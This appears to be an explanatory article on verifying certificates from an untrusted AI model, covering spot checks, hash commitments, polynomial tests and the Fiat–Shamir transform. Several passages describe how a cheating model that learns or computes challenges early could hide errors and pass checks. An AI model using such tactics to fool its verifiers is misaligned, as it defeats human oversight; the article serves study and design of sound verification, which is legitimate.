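# Soundness of AI-Generated Certificates When the Verifier's Challenges Are Known in Advance

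## What is a certificate from an untrusted AI, and why does checking it take random challenges?

In computer science, a certificate is a message that accompanies an answer and lets someone else confirm the answer with much less work than finding it took. For example, finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route by hand. Theorists call the party that makes and supports a claim the *prover*, and the party that accepts or rejects it the *verifier*. The verifier has far less computing power than the prover.

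In work on AI safety, the prover is an AI model that nobody has good reason to trust, and the verifier is a person or a small program. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a language model that writes long legal contracts. Only a person can judge whether a passage is correct, and a developer cannot pay a lawyer to read a whole contract for every training example. The developer needs a check that uses few human judgements and still catches bad contracts, whatever the model does to get them accepted.

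### Completeness and soundness

A good checking procedure accepts true claims that come with honest proofs, a property called *completeness*, and rejects false claims, a property called *soundness*. Procedures that make random choices sometimes err, so the formal definitions bound the probability of error. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) requires that the procedure accept an honest prover's proof of a true claim with probability at least 1 − c, and accept a proof of a false claim with probability at most s, whatever strategy the prover uses. The number s is the *soundness error*.

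Both probabilities are taken only over the verifier's own random draws. A soundness error of 1% means that the verifier accepts any given false claim with probability at most 1%, whatever strategy the prover uses. This bound doesn't depend on the model's motives or on how often it makes mistakes, and it is not the share of accepted claims that are false. Textbooks often require only an error below one third, because repetition reduces it. If honest proofs always pass, a verifier who runs the procedure k times with fresh randomness, and accepts only if every run succeeds, cuts the error from s to s^k.

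Soundness can be statistical or computational. *Statistical soundness* holds against provers with unlimited computing power. *Computational soundness* holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Convincing proofs of false claims may exist, but finding one would require breaking some piece of cryptography. Theorists call a protocol with this weaker guarantee an *argument*. The main advantage of relying on cryptography is that messages can be much shorter.

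### Reading every line, or a few random places

The traditional certificate is a written proof. The verifier checks that each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. This takes no randomness, and the soundness error is zero. AI models now write such proofs in formal languages that a program can check. But the checking time grows with the length of the proof, and for some true claims nobody knows a short proof. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of proving that no route passes through all the towns. A prover can show that such a route exists by drawing it, but the obvious proof that none exists goes through every possible route, and there may be exponentially many.

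The verifier of a probabilistic proof saves time by checking only a few random places, and accepts a small chance of error in return. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, compares this verifier to a lazy referee at a mathematics journal. By the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, proved in the 1990s, a prover can rewrite any traditional proof in a redundant format so that this referee gains high confidence in it from reading a few words. The referee must choose those words at random, because a prover who could predict them would need to get only those right.

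### A spot check on 10,000 answers

Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions about a long contract, each with a page of reasoning, and claims that the answers are right. A lawyer needs one minute to check an answer. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, but checking 200 would take a little over three.

The model must fix its answers to all 10,000 questions before the lawyer picks 200 at random to check. Otherwise, it could prepare those 200 with care and have nothing for the other 9,800. The model could fix its answers by sending all of them to the lawyer, but a *commitment* does the same job in a few bytes. A commitment is a short value that binds the prover to data it can later reveal in part but cannot change.

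The standard way to commit to a long list is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The prover hashes each answer, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single value remains. The prover sends this value, called the root, to the verifier as the commitment.

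To *open* one answer, the prover sends the answer and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For 10,000 answers, this takes 14 hashes, because a tree with 14 levels of hashing has room for 2^14 = 16,384 answers. The verifier recomputes the path from the answer to the top and compares the result with the root. To show a different answer in the same place, the prover would need two different inputs that hash to the same value somewhere along the path. With a good 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair takes around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make. Because the binding depends on this difficulty, the spot check is an argument, with only computational soundness.

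After receiving the root, the lawyer draws 200 positions at random and sends them to the model. These positions are the *challenge*, a random value that the verifier sends and the prover must answer. The model opens the 200 answers, and the lawyer checks that each matches the root and then whether it is correct.

If 1% of the answers are wrong, a random opening misses the errors with probability 0.99. All 200 openings miss them with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. In general, when a fraction ε of the answers is wrong, q openings miss every error with probability (1 − ε)^q. The table gives this chance for a few cases. (The true figures are slightly lower if the lawyer never draws the same position twice.)

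| Openings | 0.1% wrong (10 answers) | 1% wrong (100 answers) | 5% wrong (500 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | below 1 in 100 billion |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | negligible |

If 1% of the answers are wrong, two hundred openings work about as well on a list of ten million as on a list of 10,000. But if only one of the 10,000 answers is wrong, the lawyer misses it 98% of the time.

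Chen and colleagues build their protocol around this limit. They use 2/ε openings, or 200 when ε is 1%, and a separate argument to show that the committed answers lead to the model's conclusion. They then assume that the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same if a fraction ε of the answers changes. They defend this assumption by arguing that human judges err anyway, so a conclusion that depends on one judgement is worth little. That is reasonable for an overall grade, but much less so for a contract that one disastrous clause can ruin. No general shortcut exists for such cases. Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that interactive proofs of this kind cannot cover every computation. When the result depends on every answer, the verifier may have to check them all.

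### One random point on a polynomial

A verifier can do far better when the claim is mathematical, because polynomials can spread a single error over almost every place the verifier might look. A polynomial is an expression such as 2 + x + x², and its degree is its highest power of x (here 2). The arithmetic takes place in a finite field. The simplest kind has F elements, the whole numbers from 0 to F − 1, where F is a prime number. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by F.

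Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points of the field. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and it equals zero wherever the two agree. Each zero r contributes a factor (x − r), so more than d zeros would make the degree greater than d, which is impossible. So if the prover's polynomial is not the true one, a random point exposes it with probability at least 1 − d/F.

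Thaler illustrates this with two short lists, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), which differ only in the third entry. Used as coefficients, they give the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x. In the field with 11 elements, these polynomials are equal only at x = 0. A verifier who compares the polynomials at a random point therefore finds the difference ten times out of eleven, compared with one time in three for a verifier who compares a random entry of the lists.

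A larger field makes a random check less likely to miss a difference. A list of 10,000 numbers gives a polynomial of degree at most 9,999. In a field of about 2.3 × 10^18 elements, a check at one random point misses a difference with probability below one in 200 trillion, even if only one number is wrong. Cryptographers often want soundness errors as small as 2^−128, which a somewhat larger field provides. In the contract example with 1% of the answers wrong, the lawyer would have to open more than half of them to reach 2^−128.

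The verifier must be able to find the true value at the random point without redoing the whole computation. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how. Suppose a prover claims that the table of numbers C is the product of two n × n tables A and B. The verifier picks a random r, forms the column x = (1, r, r², …, r^(n−1)), and compares C·x with A·(B·x). Each row of C acts as a polynomial evaluated at r, so the check misses an incorrect C with probability at most (n − 1)/F, even if only one entry is wrong. For n = 10,000, schoolbook multiplication takes about a trillion multiplications, while this check takes about 300 million.

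Longer protocols chain such tests. In the sumcheck protocol, the prover claims a value for the sum of an n-variable polynomial over a huge grid of points. In each round the verifier replaces one variable with a random value, until only one evaluation is left to check. The soundness error is at most n·d/F. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues proved this bound with a computer proof assistant.

A lawyer's opinions about a contract don't follow a polynomial, so the verifier in the contract example has to rely on spot checks. Chen and colleagues also treat the case where the outside information does follow a polynomial, as a fixed database can after suitable encoding. Their verifier then needs one query to that information, and no assumption of robustness is required.

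### Public coins, private coins and the need for surprise

Theorists call the verifier's random choices *coins*. In a *public-coin* protocol, the verifier's messages are just random values, which the prover sees as soon as the verifier draws them. The spot check is public-coin because the lawyer's message consists only of the 200 positions, and the lawyer keeps nothing secret. In a *private-coin* protocol, the verifier keeps some of its random values secret.

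Wang describes a classic private-coin proof in which the prover claims that a number a is not a square in arithmetic modulo n. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose between a random square and a times a random square, sends the result, and asks which kind it is. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell the two kinds apart. If a is a square, both kinds look the same and the prover can only guess, so it passes m rounds with probability 1/2^m. This protocol would be worthless with public coins because the prover could see the answer. Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that any private-coin proof can be replaced by a public-coin one with some overhead, but the replacement is a different protocol.

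Even with public coins, the prover must not be able to predict the challenges before it commits. The lawyer may show everyone the 200 positions, but only after the model has sent the root. Thaler attributes the power of interactive proofs to this combination of randomness and interaction. Without randomness, the prover could predict every question and write out all its answers in advance, so the exchange could be replaced by a written proof. Randomness and interaction together let a verifier check claims that, as far as anyone knows, have no short written proofs, such as the claim that no route visits every town once. The general theorem, however, allows the prover unlimited computing power.

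### Why people want a certificate without a live exchange

A certificate in the strict sense, also called a *non-interactive proof*, is a single message that a verifier can check without further exchange. The check on the product of two tables qualifies, because the prover sends C and the verifier then picks r and never has to reveal it. The spot check needs a further exchange, because somebody has to open the 200 answers after the lawyer names them, so it is not a certificate in this sense.

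That is a problem when a result has many readers. Anyone can copy a written proof, and it convinces the next reader as well as it did the first. The *transcript* of an interactive proof, the record of everything the two parties sent, may not convince anyone who did not take part. As Thaler points out, a third party cannot tell from it whether the prover answered each question without knowing the next one. Each reader who does not trust the lawyer would therefore need a separate exchange with the model.

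An auditor may also look into a decision two years later and find that the developer has retired the model or deleted the 10,000 answers behind the root, so nobody can respond to new challenges. Even if the model is still running, each new exchange costs money, because general-purpose proof systems put most of the work on the prover, which may have to redo much of it for every new set of challenges. If the proof is a single message, the prover does this work once and each reader only has to check it. The Fiat–Shamir transform is the usual way to turn a public-coin protocol into a single message. It has the prover compute the challenges itself by hashing the transcript.

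## What is lost when the prover knows the challenge early?

A prover that hashes the transcript learns each challenge without waiting for anyone to send it. How much this matters depends on whether the prover can still change what the challenge tests after learning it. Four arrangements are common, and they give very different guarantees.

| What the prover knows, and when | What remains of soundness |
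|---|---|
| It learns the challenge before it commits | Possibly nothing: a false claim may pass every time |
| It learns the challenge only after it commits | The full guarantee |
| The challenge is public from the start, in a protocol where the prover speaks only after the challenge | The full guarantee for all claims of a given length, if the error is small enough |
| It knows only the rule, usually a hash function, that turns its commitment into a challenge | As much as the prover's inability to steer the output of the rule provides |

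### Positions published in advance

Suppose the lawyer in the spot check publishes the 200 positions on Monday and the model sends its root on Tuesday. The model can then fill the other 9,800 places with nonsense and still pass every time.

The 13% chance that a list with 1% errors passes comes from the randomness of the lawyer's draw. For any list the model fixed beforehand, about 13% of the possible draws of 200 positions miss all 100 errors. A model that knows the draw can put every error in a position that wasn't drawn, which raises its chance of passing from 13% to 100%. Picking the positions by rolling dice doesn't prevent this if the model sees the result before writing the list.

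Knowing only some of the positions early also weakens the check. If the model learns 100 of the 200 positions early, it can keep its errors away from them, and only the other 100 openings can reveal an error. Its chance of passing with 100 wrong answers rises to 37%. Choosing at random among ten published lists of 200 positions is worse still. Together the lists cover at most 2,000 positions, so a model that answers these correctly can get the other 8,000 wrong and always pass. Positions can also leak slowly, for example when a developer trains a new model on data that contains them, or when a lawyer reuses one secret list and the model learns from each verdict.

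A hash function partly restores the right order. The rule that turns a root into 200 positions can be public, but the model cannot compute the positions until it has a root, and any change to the answers changes both. However, nothing binds the model to its first root, so it can try different lists of answers until it gets favorable positions.

### When the verifier speaks first

Learning the challenge early does much less harm in a protocol where the verifier already speaks first. In such a protocol, the verifier sends a random string, and the prover reads it and sends one reply. The soundness error therefore already accounts for a prover that sees the string before writing anything. Theorists call the class of claims that a prover can support this way AM, after Arthur, the verifier, and Merlin, the powerful but untrusted prover.

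*Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) describes such a protocol for the claim that two networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the points in one turns it into the other. Nobody knows short written proofs for all claims of this kind. The protocol turns the claim into one about the size of a set, which contains every network that one can get by renaming the points of either network. Leaving aside networks with internal symmetries, this set is twice as large if the two networks differ as if they are the same. The verifier sends a random function that gives every network a short label, and the prover must find a member of the set whose label is all zeros. With labels of a suitable length, the prover can do this at least a third of the time if the networks differ, and at most a quarter of the time if they don't. Repeating the protocol then separates the two cases reliably.

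The verifier normally draws a fresh random string for each claim, but if the error is small enough, it can draw one long string, publish it and use it for every claim of a given length. Suppose a claim takes n bits to write and, for any false claim, at most half of the possible strings allow a convincing reply. The verifier runs t copies of the protocol in parallel, each with its own random string, and accepts only if the prover replies convincingly in every copy. For any one false claim, convincing replies to all t strings exist with probability at most 2^−t.

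There are at most 2^n claims of n bits. The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. It follows that the published strings fail for one or more false claims with probability at most

2^n × 2^−t = 2^(n−t).

With claims of 1,000 bits and 1,100 copies, the probability that some false claim has a convincing certificate is at most 2^−100, or less than one in 10^30. Otherwise, there is no such certificate for the prover to find, even if it studies the strings for years with unlimited computing power and chooses its claim after reading them. *Derandomization in Cryptography* (Barak, Ong and Vadhan, 2005) explains why. The randomness serves only to obtain a string with a certain fixed property, here that no reply makes the verifier accept a false claim. Whether a string has that property doesn't depend on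 the adversary or on how long it computes.

This is the textbook argument that AM lies in NP/poly, the class of claims with short certificates that an efficient verifier can check, given one extra string for each claim length. Lecture notes from Boston University use the same counting argument to show that one fixed string can replace an ordinary algorithm's random choices on all inputs of a given length.

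The argument requires more copies than there are bits in the claim, so the certificate is longer than the claim and takes longer to read. If the claim consisted of all 10,000 answers about the contract, at 3,000 characters each, it would be 240 million bits long, and the verifier would need more than 240 million copies. The argument also assumes that the prover had no influence on the published string.

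In *Zaps and Their Applications*, Dwork and Naor start from a one-message proof that is sound if both parties share a random string, but they have no trusted party to supply one. A verifier who chose the string alone might pick one that makes the prover's message leak secrets. If each party contributed a string and the two were combined bit by bit, a prover that moved second could set the result to any value, including one that lets it support a false claim. So they have the verifier send many random blocks, and the prover picks a single string and combines it with every block.

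A prover that knows the challenge early can choose its string after seeing the challenge, so the union bound must cover every possible string as well as every claim. For n-bit claims and an ℓ-bit string, that means 2^(n+ℓ) possibilities instead of 2^n. With 1,000-bit claims, a 500-bit string and an error of 1/2 per block, the verifier needs 1,600 blocks to bound the total error by 2^−100. It can then reuse those blocks for all later claims of that length.

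Barak and colleagues removed the random draw altogether by assuming that certain problems solvable in exponential time have no much faster solution of a particular kind. This assumption is unproven, but they consider it plausible. Under it, a fixed program can print a list of challenges such that, for every false claim, at least one challenge on the list has no convincing reply. The prover answers the whole list, so the verifier uses no randomness and the soundness error is zero.

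### When the prover commits first

The union bound argument doesn't work for the spot check. It shows that a good string exists, which for the spot check would be a set of 200 positions that includes an error from every bad list. No such set exists, because for any 200 positions some list is right in all of them and wrong everywhere else. A fixed set would need at least 9,901 positions to catch every list with 100 errors among 10,000 answers.

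When the prover commits first, the soundness error applies to each possible first message separately. If the challenge is public from the start, the prover can choose its first message to suit the challenge, so the union bound must cover every pair of a claim and a first message. Repetition doesn't help if each copy of the protocol has its own first message. With 256-bit first messages and an error of 1/2, each extra copy halves the error but multiplies the number of possible first messages by 2^256.

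Short certificates that the verifier can test repeatedly are an exception. Bun treats protocols in which the prover sends a complete certificate before seeing the random choices the verifier uses to check it. Theorists call this class MA because Merlin, the prover, moves before Arthur, the verifier. Repeating the check reduces the error without lengthening the certificate. Once the error for a certificate of p bits is down to 2^−2p, the union bound over all 2^p certificates shows that, for a given false claim, a random string lets any certificate pass with probability at most 2^−p. The verifier could therefore have revealed its string first. If claims and certificates are each 1,000 bits long and each test has an error of 1/2, 2,100 tests reduce the probability that a string fails for any false claim to at most 2^−100.

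The root of a hash tree is also short, at 256 bits, but it stands for a list of 240 million bits that a cheating model can choose. Provers have similar freedom in *succinct arguments* in general, which are much shorter and faster to check than the computation they are about. Their verifiers save work by checking far less than the prover chooses, so for a fixed challenge, convincing proofs of false claims probably exist. Safety then depends on drawing the challenge late or making those proofs too hard to find.

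### Who picks the claim, and when

The prover may also be free to choose what it claims. In the polynomial example, suppose (2, 1, 1) is the correct list and (2, 1, 0) is a false one. The verifier draws one of the field's 11 points at random, publishes it, and will compare any claimed list with the correct one at that point. A claim of (2, 1, 0) fixed before the draw passes only if the point is 0, which has a probability of 1 in 11. But if the prover picks its claim after reading the point, it can always find a false list that passes, because 120 of the 1,330 false lists agree with the correct one at any given point. In a much larger field, the fixed claim would have a negligible chance of passing, but a prover that chose its claim after reading the point could still always find a false list that passes.

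The published point is an example of *public parameters*, values that everyone knows before the prover writes any proof. In a large field, the check has *non-adaptive soundness*, meaning that for any false claim fixed before the verifier draws the parameters, the prover succeeds only with small probability. *Adaptive soundness* requires the same when the prover picks its claim after seeing the parameters, and the check lacks it no matter how large the field is. Pass notes in *Unprovable Security of Perfect NIZK and Non-interactive Non-malleable Commitments* that the original 1988 definition of non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs (single-message proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true) was non-adaptive, and that Feige, Lapidot and Shamir introduced the adaptive version in 1990.

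Whether a verifier needs adaptive or non-adaptive soundness depends on who asks the questions. If a lawyer asks a question with ten possible answers, only one of them right, the model can choose among only nine false claims, so its chance of cheating successfully is at most nine times the non-adaptive error. A model that writes the whole contract, as in the example of Chen and colleagues, has a vast number of claims to choose from, and it may know the parameters while it writes. Wu says in *Adaptively-Sound SNARGs for NP from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that soundness for succinct arguments should be adaptive.

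Non-adaptive soundness implies adaptive soundness if the error is small enough. If a prover that picks its own n-bit claim cheats successfully with probability ε, there is some false claim on which it succeeds with probability at least ε/2^n. A non-adaptive error below 2^−(n+100) therefore guarantees an adaptive error below 2^−100. For arguments, achieving such a small non-adaptive error requires much stronger cryptography than usual. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) states the standard result for claims of at most λ^c bits, where c is below 1 and the security parameter λ sets the strength of the cryptography. If c is 1/2, a 1,000-bit claim needs a λ of at least one million, whereas typical systems use 128 or 256.

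Other routes to adaptive soundness also have limits. Abe and Fehr point out that the zero-knowledge schemes of Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai achieve it only if the claims are restricted, for example to a maximum size fixed in advance. Abe and Fehr built a scheme without that restriction, but it relies on a less standard kind of assumption. Pass later found a reason for the difficulty in proofs that hide the prover's evidence even from an observer with unlimited computing power. No technique that treats the attacker as a black box can derive the adaptive soundness of such proofs from standard assumptions, unless those assumptions are false.

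In *Single-to-Multi-Theorem Transformations for Non-Interactive Statistical Zero-Knowledge*, Fischlin and Rohrbach distinguish two definitions of adaptive soundness. The *exclusive* version considers only provers whose claims are always false, while the *penalising* version considers all provers and counts an attempt as a failure if the claim was true. The penalising version is stronger, and Pass's result concerns only that version. Fischlin and Rohrbach argue that the exclusive version may be enough for many cryptographic applications. But it gives no direct guarantee about an AI model that is usually right but occasionally wrong, so certificates from such a model need the penalising version.

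## How does the Fiat–Shamir transform do without a live verifier?

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces each random challenge with a hash of the claim and everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can then publish the whole exchange as one message, and readers can recompute the hashes and check the answers. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced the idea in 1986 as a way to sign messages, and designers of succinct arguments now use it routinely.

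### From smart cards to signatures

Fiat and Shamir's *How To Prove Yourself* starts from a live protocol for smart cards. Each card holds several secret numbers, which are square roots in arithmetic modulo a large number whose factors only the issuer knows. To identify itself to a reader, the card picks a random number and sends its square. The reader sends back a few random bits, and the card replies with the product of its random number and the secret numbers that the bits select. Over a few rounds, the reader sends perhaps 20 bits. A forger without the secrets can prepare for only one guess at those bits, so it passes with probability 2^−20, about one in a million.

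Fiat and Shamir considered that enough for most purposes. Even if a forger loses only a card that costs $1 to make on each failed attempt, each success costs about a million dollars.

Fiat and Shamir then noticed that the reader's bits carry no information and prevent cheating only because the card cannot predict them. A public function f can therefore supply the bits instead. The signer prepares all the squares at once, applies f to the message and the squares, and takes the first bits of the output as the challenge. The signature consists of those bits and the answers. To check it, a reader computes the squares from the answers, applies f to the message and those squares, and compares the first bits of the output with the bits in the signature.

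Without a live verifier, a forger can fail any number of times without consequence, checking whether each signature will pass before sending it and discarding the ones that won't. Fiat and Shamir therefore raised the number of challenge bits from 20 to at least 72. That was a comfortable margin in 1986, but the world's bitcoin miners now compute more than 2^72 hashes every minute.

### The transform step by step

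The same recipe works for any public-coin protocol. Orrù and Yun (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft technical specification, set it out as follows:

1. The prover feeds the hash function an identifier for the proof system and the application, and then the claim.
2. It computes its first message as it would in the live protocol, and feeds that in too.
3. It reads off as much output as the first challenge needs, and treats this as the verifier's message.
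4. It computes its next message, feeds it in, reads off the next challenge, and continues to the end.
5. It publishes its own messages. The challenges need not be included, because anyone can recompute them.

The verifier repeats the hashing and then applies the same checks as in the live protocol.

Orrù and Yun give a small example that uses the sumcheck protocol. The prover claims that the 16 numbers 1, 2, 4, …, 32,768 add up to 65,535. The arithmetic is in the field with 2^31 − 1 elements, and the 16 numbers are the values of a four-variable polynomial. The prover first splits the list into two halves with sums 21,845 and 43,690, and sends the polynomial 21,845 + 21,845X, which equals these sums at X = 0 and X = 1. The verifier checks that the two sums add up to 65,535.

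In a live exchange, the verifier would now pick a random point r₁, and the prover would have to prove that the value of its polynomial there is correct. In the hashed version, r₁ is the hash of the identifier, the number of variables, the claimed sum and the two coefficients. The second challenge is the hash of those inputs and the next two coefficients, and so on. After four rounds, the proof consists of eight coefficients, or 32 bytes. The verifier still needs the value of the four-variable polynomial at one random point, which in practice comes from a commitment to the polynomial.

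If the prover alters its first message, r₁ changes, and so does every later challenge.

### Kilian's argument and Micali's certificate

Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol is the model case for succinct arguments. It combines a hash tree with the redundant proof format of the PCP theorem and has four messages. First, the verifier names a collision-resistant hash function. The prover rewrites its proof in the redundant format, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root. The verifier then sends random bits that determine which places to read, and the prover opens those places.

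This is the contract spot check, except that a wrong contract may contain only one bad answer, while the redundant format spreads the fault in any false proof over a large part of the string. Suppose the string has 2^40 symbols, about a trillion, and a test that reads three of them misses a false proof half the time. Then 128 tests reduce the error to 2^−128 and need 384 openings. Each opening takes 40 hashes of 32 bytes, so the whole reply is about half a megabyte. Doubling the string's length would add only 12 kilobytes to the reply.

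*Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) removes the need for a live verifier. Stanford lecture notes summarize its construction as Kilian's protocol plus the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover hashes the claim and the root to determine which places to open, then publishes the root and the openings together. Micali showed that, with an ideal hash function, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. For example, if a prover's search establishes that no route visits every town once, a reader can check the certificate without repeating the search.

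The redundant strings in Kilian's protocol are too long for most practical uses. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2016) introduced a more flexible format in which the prover sends several long messages, with fresh randomness from the verifier in between, and the verifier reads a few places in each. Many of today's succinct arguments have this form. They require much less computation from the prover than Kilian's protocol, but they have more rounds, which can weaken soundness once a hash function supplies the challenges.

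### What the random oracle proof shows

The standard security proof replaces the hash function with a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that draws a fresh random output for each new input, gives the same output when an input is repeated, and reveals its values only one query at a time. Fiat and Shamir already assumed "a truly random function" in their proof.

In a protocol with one challenge, a prover making a false claim can succeed only if it gets a *bad challenge*, meaning one it could answer convincingly given its first message. If the live protocol has a soundness error of ε, at most a fraction ε of all challenges are bad for any first message. Each time the prover submits a new claim and first message to the oracle, it gets a fresh random challenge, which is bad with probability at most ε. By the union bound, q queries produce a bad challenge with probability at most qε. The prover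 could also submit a proof without first querying the oracle about it, which gives it one more chance, so the full bound is (q + 1)ε.

The bound counts only queries, so it holds no matter how much the prover computes between them. It also gives adaptive soundness, because every query contains the claim. A prover that keeps changing its claim uses up a query each time and gains nothing over one that keeps changing its first message.

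In Micali's construction, the prover could also try to break the hash tree by finding two inputs with the same hash. With 256-bit outputs, a prover making q queries finds such a pair with probability below q²/2^256. The total error is therefore about qε + q²/2^256. For ε = 2^−128 and 2^64 queries, this is about 2^−64.

A real hash function is a short public program that a prover can study, so the proof rules out only attacks that would work with any hash function. Fiat and Shamir acknowledged that specialised attacks might exist, but thought they would merely show that the chosen function was "demonstrably non-random". *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes the transform as a heuristic because nobody has a general proof of its soundness based on well-studied mathematical problems. Some protocols fail with every real hash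 function, even when the hash input includes everything it should.

### The price of retries

In a live exchange, a soundness error of 2^−40 gives a cheating prover one chance in a trillion, and a failed attempt alerts the verifier. When a hash function supplies the challenges, the prover can make 2^40 attempts in private, which gives it a 63% chance of finding at least one bad challenge. A modern graphics card computes more than a billion simple hashes a second, so 2^40 hashes take less than 20 minutes. If each attempt needs more than one hash, the time increases by a modest factor.

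Designers therefore choose the error ε so that qε stays tiny for the largest number of hashes q an attacker could compute. If ε is 2^−128, an attacker who computes 2^80 hashes succeeds with probability at most about 2^−48. Mathematical proofs can reach such a small error with little extra work, by using a larger field or a few hundred more openings.

The Fiat–Shamir transform requires far too many openings for a human to check. If 1% of the 10,000 answers about a contract are wrong, 200 random openings miss every error 13% of the time, so a model that derives the positions from its own root needs about eight attempts on average to find positions that miss them all. To reduce that probability to 2^−40, the lawyer would have to read about 2,400 answers, which would take 40 hours. Even then, a model that can compute 2^40 hashes would have a good chance of passing.

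Quantum computers would make cheating easier still. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (Don, Fehr and Majenz, 2020) showed that, for protocols with one challenge, a quantum prover making q hash queries can raise its chance of cheating successfully by a factor of about q², instead of q. Earlier work had proved that this is the largest possible gain, up to a constant factor. The paper's attack uses quantum search, which finds a rare item in about the square root of the usual number of attempts.

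### The price of rounds

A live verifier gives the prover one chance in each round, but a prover that computes its own challenges can go back to any earlier point, change a message and get a new challenge. It can also keep a favorable challenge from one round while it works on the next.

*Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* (Attema, Fehr and Klooß, 2023) illustrates this with a simple protocol repeated several times in sequence. If there are four repetitions, each with an error of 2^−32, the live error is 2^−128 because the prover must be lucky all four times. With a hash function, the prover needs about 2^32 attempts for each repetition, or 2^34 in total, which is within reach of an ordinary computer. In general, if a protocol has k challenges and a live error of ε, its error after the transform can be up to roughly q^k·ε, where q is the number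 of hash queries the prover makes.

Most useful protocols do much better than this worst case, and cryptographers have two ways to show it. One is *state-restoration soundness*, which measures the error in a live game where the prover may rewind the verifier to any earlier point and receive a fresh challenge, up to q times. The hash function gives the prover the same freedom, so a protocol with a small error in this game is also safe after the transform.

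*Round-by-round soundness* is often easier to check. It requires a rule that labels every partial transcript as doomed or not. A false claim must start out doomed, and the verifier must reject any complete transcript that is still doomed. Whatever the prover sends from a doomed position, the next random challenge must have a probability of at most ε of making the transcript no longer doomed. Each hash query gives the prover one such chance to escape, so the total error after q queries is about qε, regardless of the number of rounds.

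In the sumcheck protocol, a position is doomed as long as the value the prover must defend is false. The prover escapes only if the challenge is a point where its false polynomial agrees with the true one, which has probability at most d/F for degree d and a field with F elements. The error after the transform is therefore about q·d/F for a prover that computes q hashes, even with a hundred rounds. In an example that Orrù and Yun present only as a toy, d is 1 and F is about 2^31, so a few billion hashes would be enough to cheat. With a field of 2^128 elements, a prover that computed 2^64 hashes would succeed with probability about 2^−64.

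The repeated protocol fails this test because its round-by-round error is 2^−32, the error of a single repetition. After the transform, soundness depends on how likely the prover is to escape in one round, so the product of these probabilities over all the rounds can be misleading.

Attema and colleagues proved a similar result for a large family of protocols used in practice, called *special-sound* protocols. In these, anyone who collects the prover's valid answers to enough different challenges in each round can compute the evidence for the claim. The transform increases the *knowledge error*, the probability that a prover without such evidence passes, by a factor of at most q + 1, however many rounds there are. Earlier proofs that the error grows only linearly in q needed extra assumptions, such as an idealised model of the algebra or commitments built from hashes. Attema and colleagues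 also remark that most papers on these protocols had ignored this increase.

Their second result is a warning. Running several copies of a protocol in parallel reduces its error in a live exchange. But if the protocol has several rounds, a prover that computes its own challenges can be lucky in some copies in the first round and in others later. For t copies of a typical special-sound protocol with k challenges and an error of κ per copy, where t is at least k, Attema and colleagues describe an attack that succeeds with probability of about

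½ · q^k · κ^t / k^(k+t).

The loss again grows as q^k. The problem affects real designs, including some protocols based on lattices, a leading candidate for cryptography that resists quantum computers.

The table compares five protocols that all have a live error of 2^−128. In each case the prover computes 2^36 hashes, about 69 billion.

| Live protocol | Chance of cheating after the transform |
|---|---|
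| One challenge | At most about 2^−92 |
| One challenge, with a quantum prover | About 2^−56, up to a constant factor |
| Four one-challenge protocols in sequence, each with an error of 2^−32 | Close to 1 |
| One special-sound protocol with four challenges | At most about 2^−92 |
| Eight parallel copies of a special-sound protocol with four challenges, each copy with an error of 2^−16 | About 1 in 500 with the published attack |

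Parallel repetition remains safe when there is only one challenge, as in Micali's construction, where a single hash determines all the places to open. For protocols with many rounds, a larger field is usually better because it reduces the error in every round.

### What has to go into the hash

The random oracle argument assumes that each query fixes the claim and every message up to that point. If the hash omits a value, the prover can still change that value after seeing the challenge, like a model that is given the lawyer's 200 positions before it commits.

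Cryptographers call the transform *strong* if the hash covers the full claim and *weak* if it doesn't. With the weak version, a cheating prover may be able to finish a proof and then look for a claim that fits it. Orrù and Yun cite an example from a 2012 paper by Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi on the transform's pitfalls and the voting system Helios. The prover claims that two public values hide the same secret number. If the hash covers only the prover's first message, the prover can choose the public values last and "prove" that they hide the same number when they don't.

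The claim includes its parameters. In the sumcheck example, the hash must cover the number of variables as well as the sum. In proofs about points on an elliptic curve, it must cover the fixed reference points used in the claim. For the contract, it would have to cover the text, the list of questions and the conclusion the answers are meant to support.

The encoding must also turn different inputs into different strings of bytes. Orrù and Yun warn that joining "SV1" and "22" gives the same string, "SV122", as joining "SV12" and "2". They require encodings in which no valid value is the beginning of another. The identifier must also name the application, so that nobody can reuse a proof from one application in another.

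Converting the hash output to a challenge can also introduce errors. If a program reduces a random number modulo M, some remainders may come up slightly more often than others, and this bias adds to the soundness error. Orrù and Yun recommend reading 16 more bytes than the challenge needs, which keeps the bias below 2^−128.

### When implementations left something out

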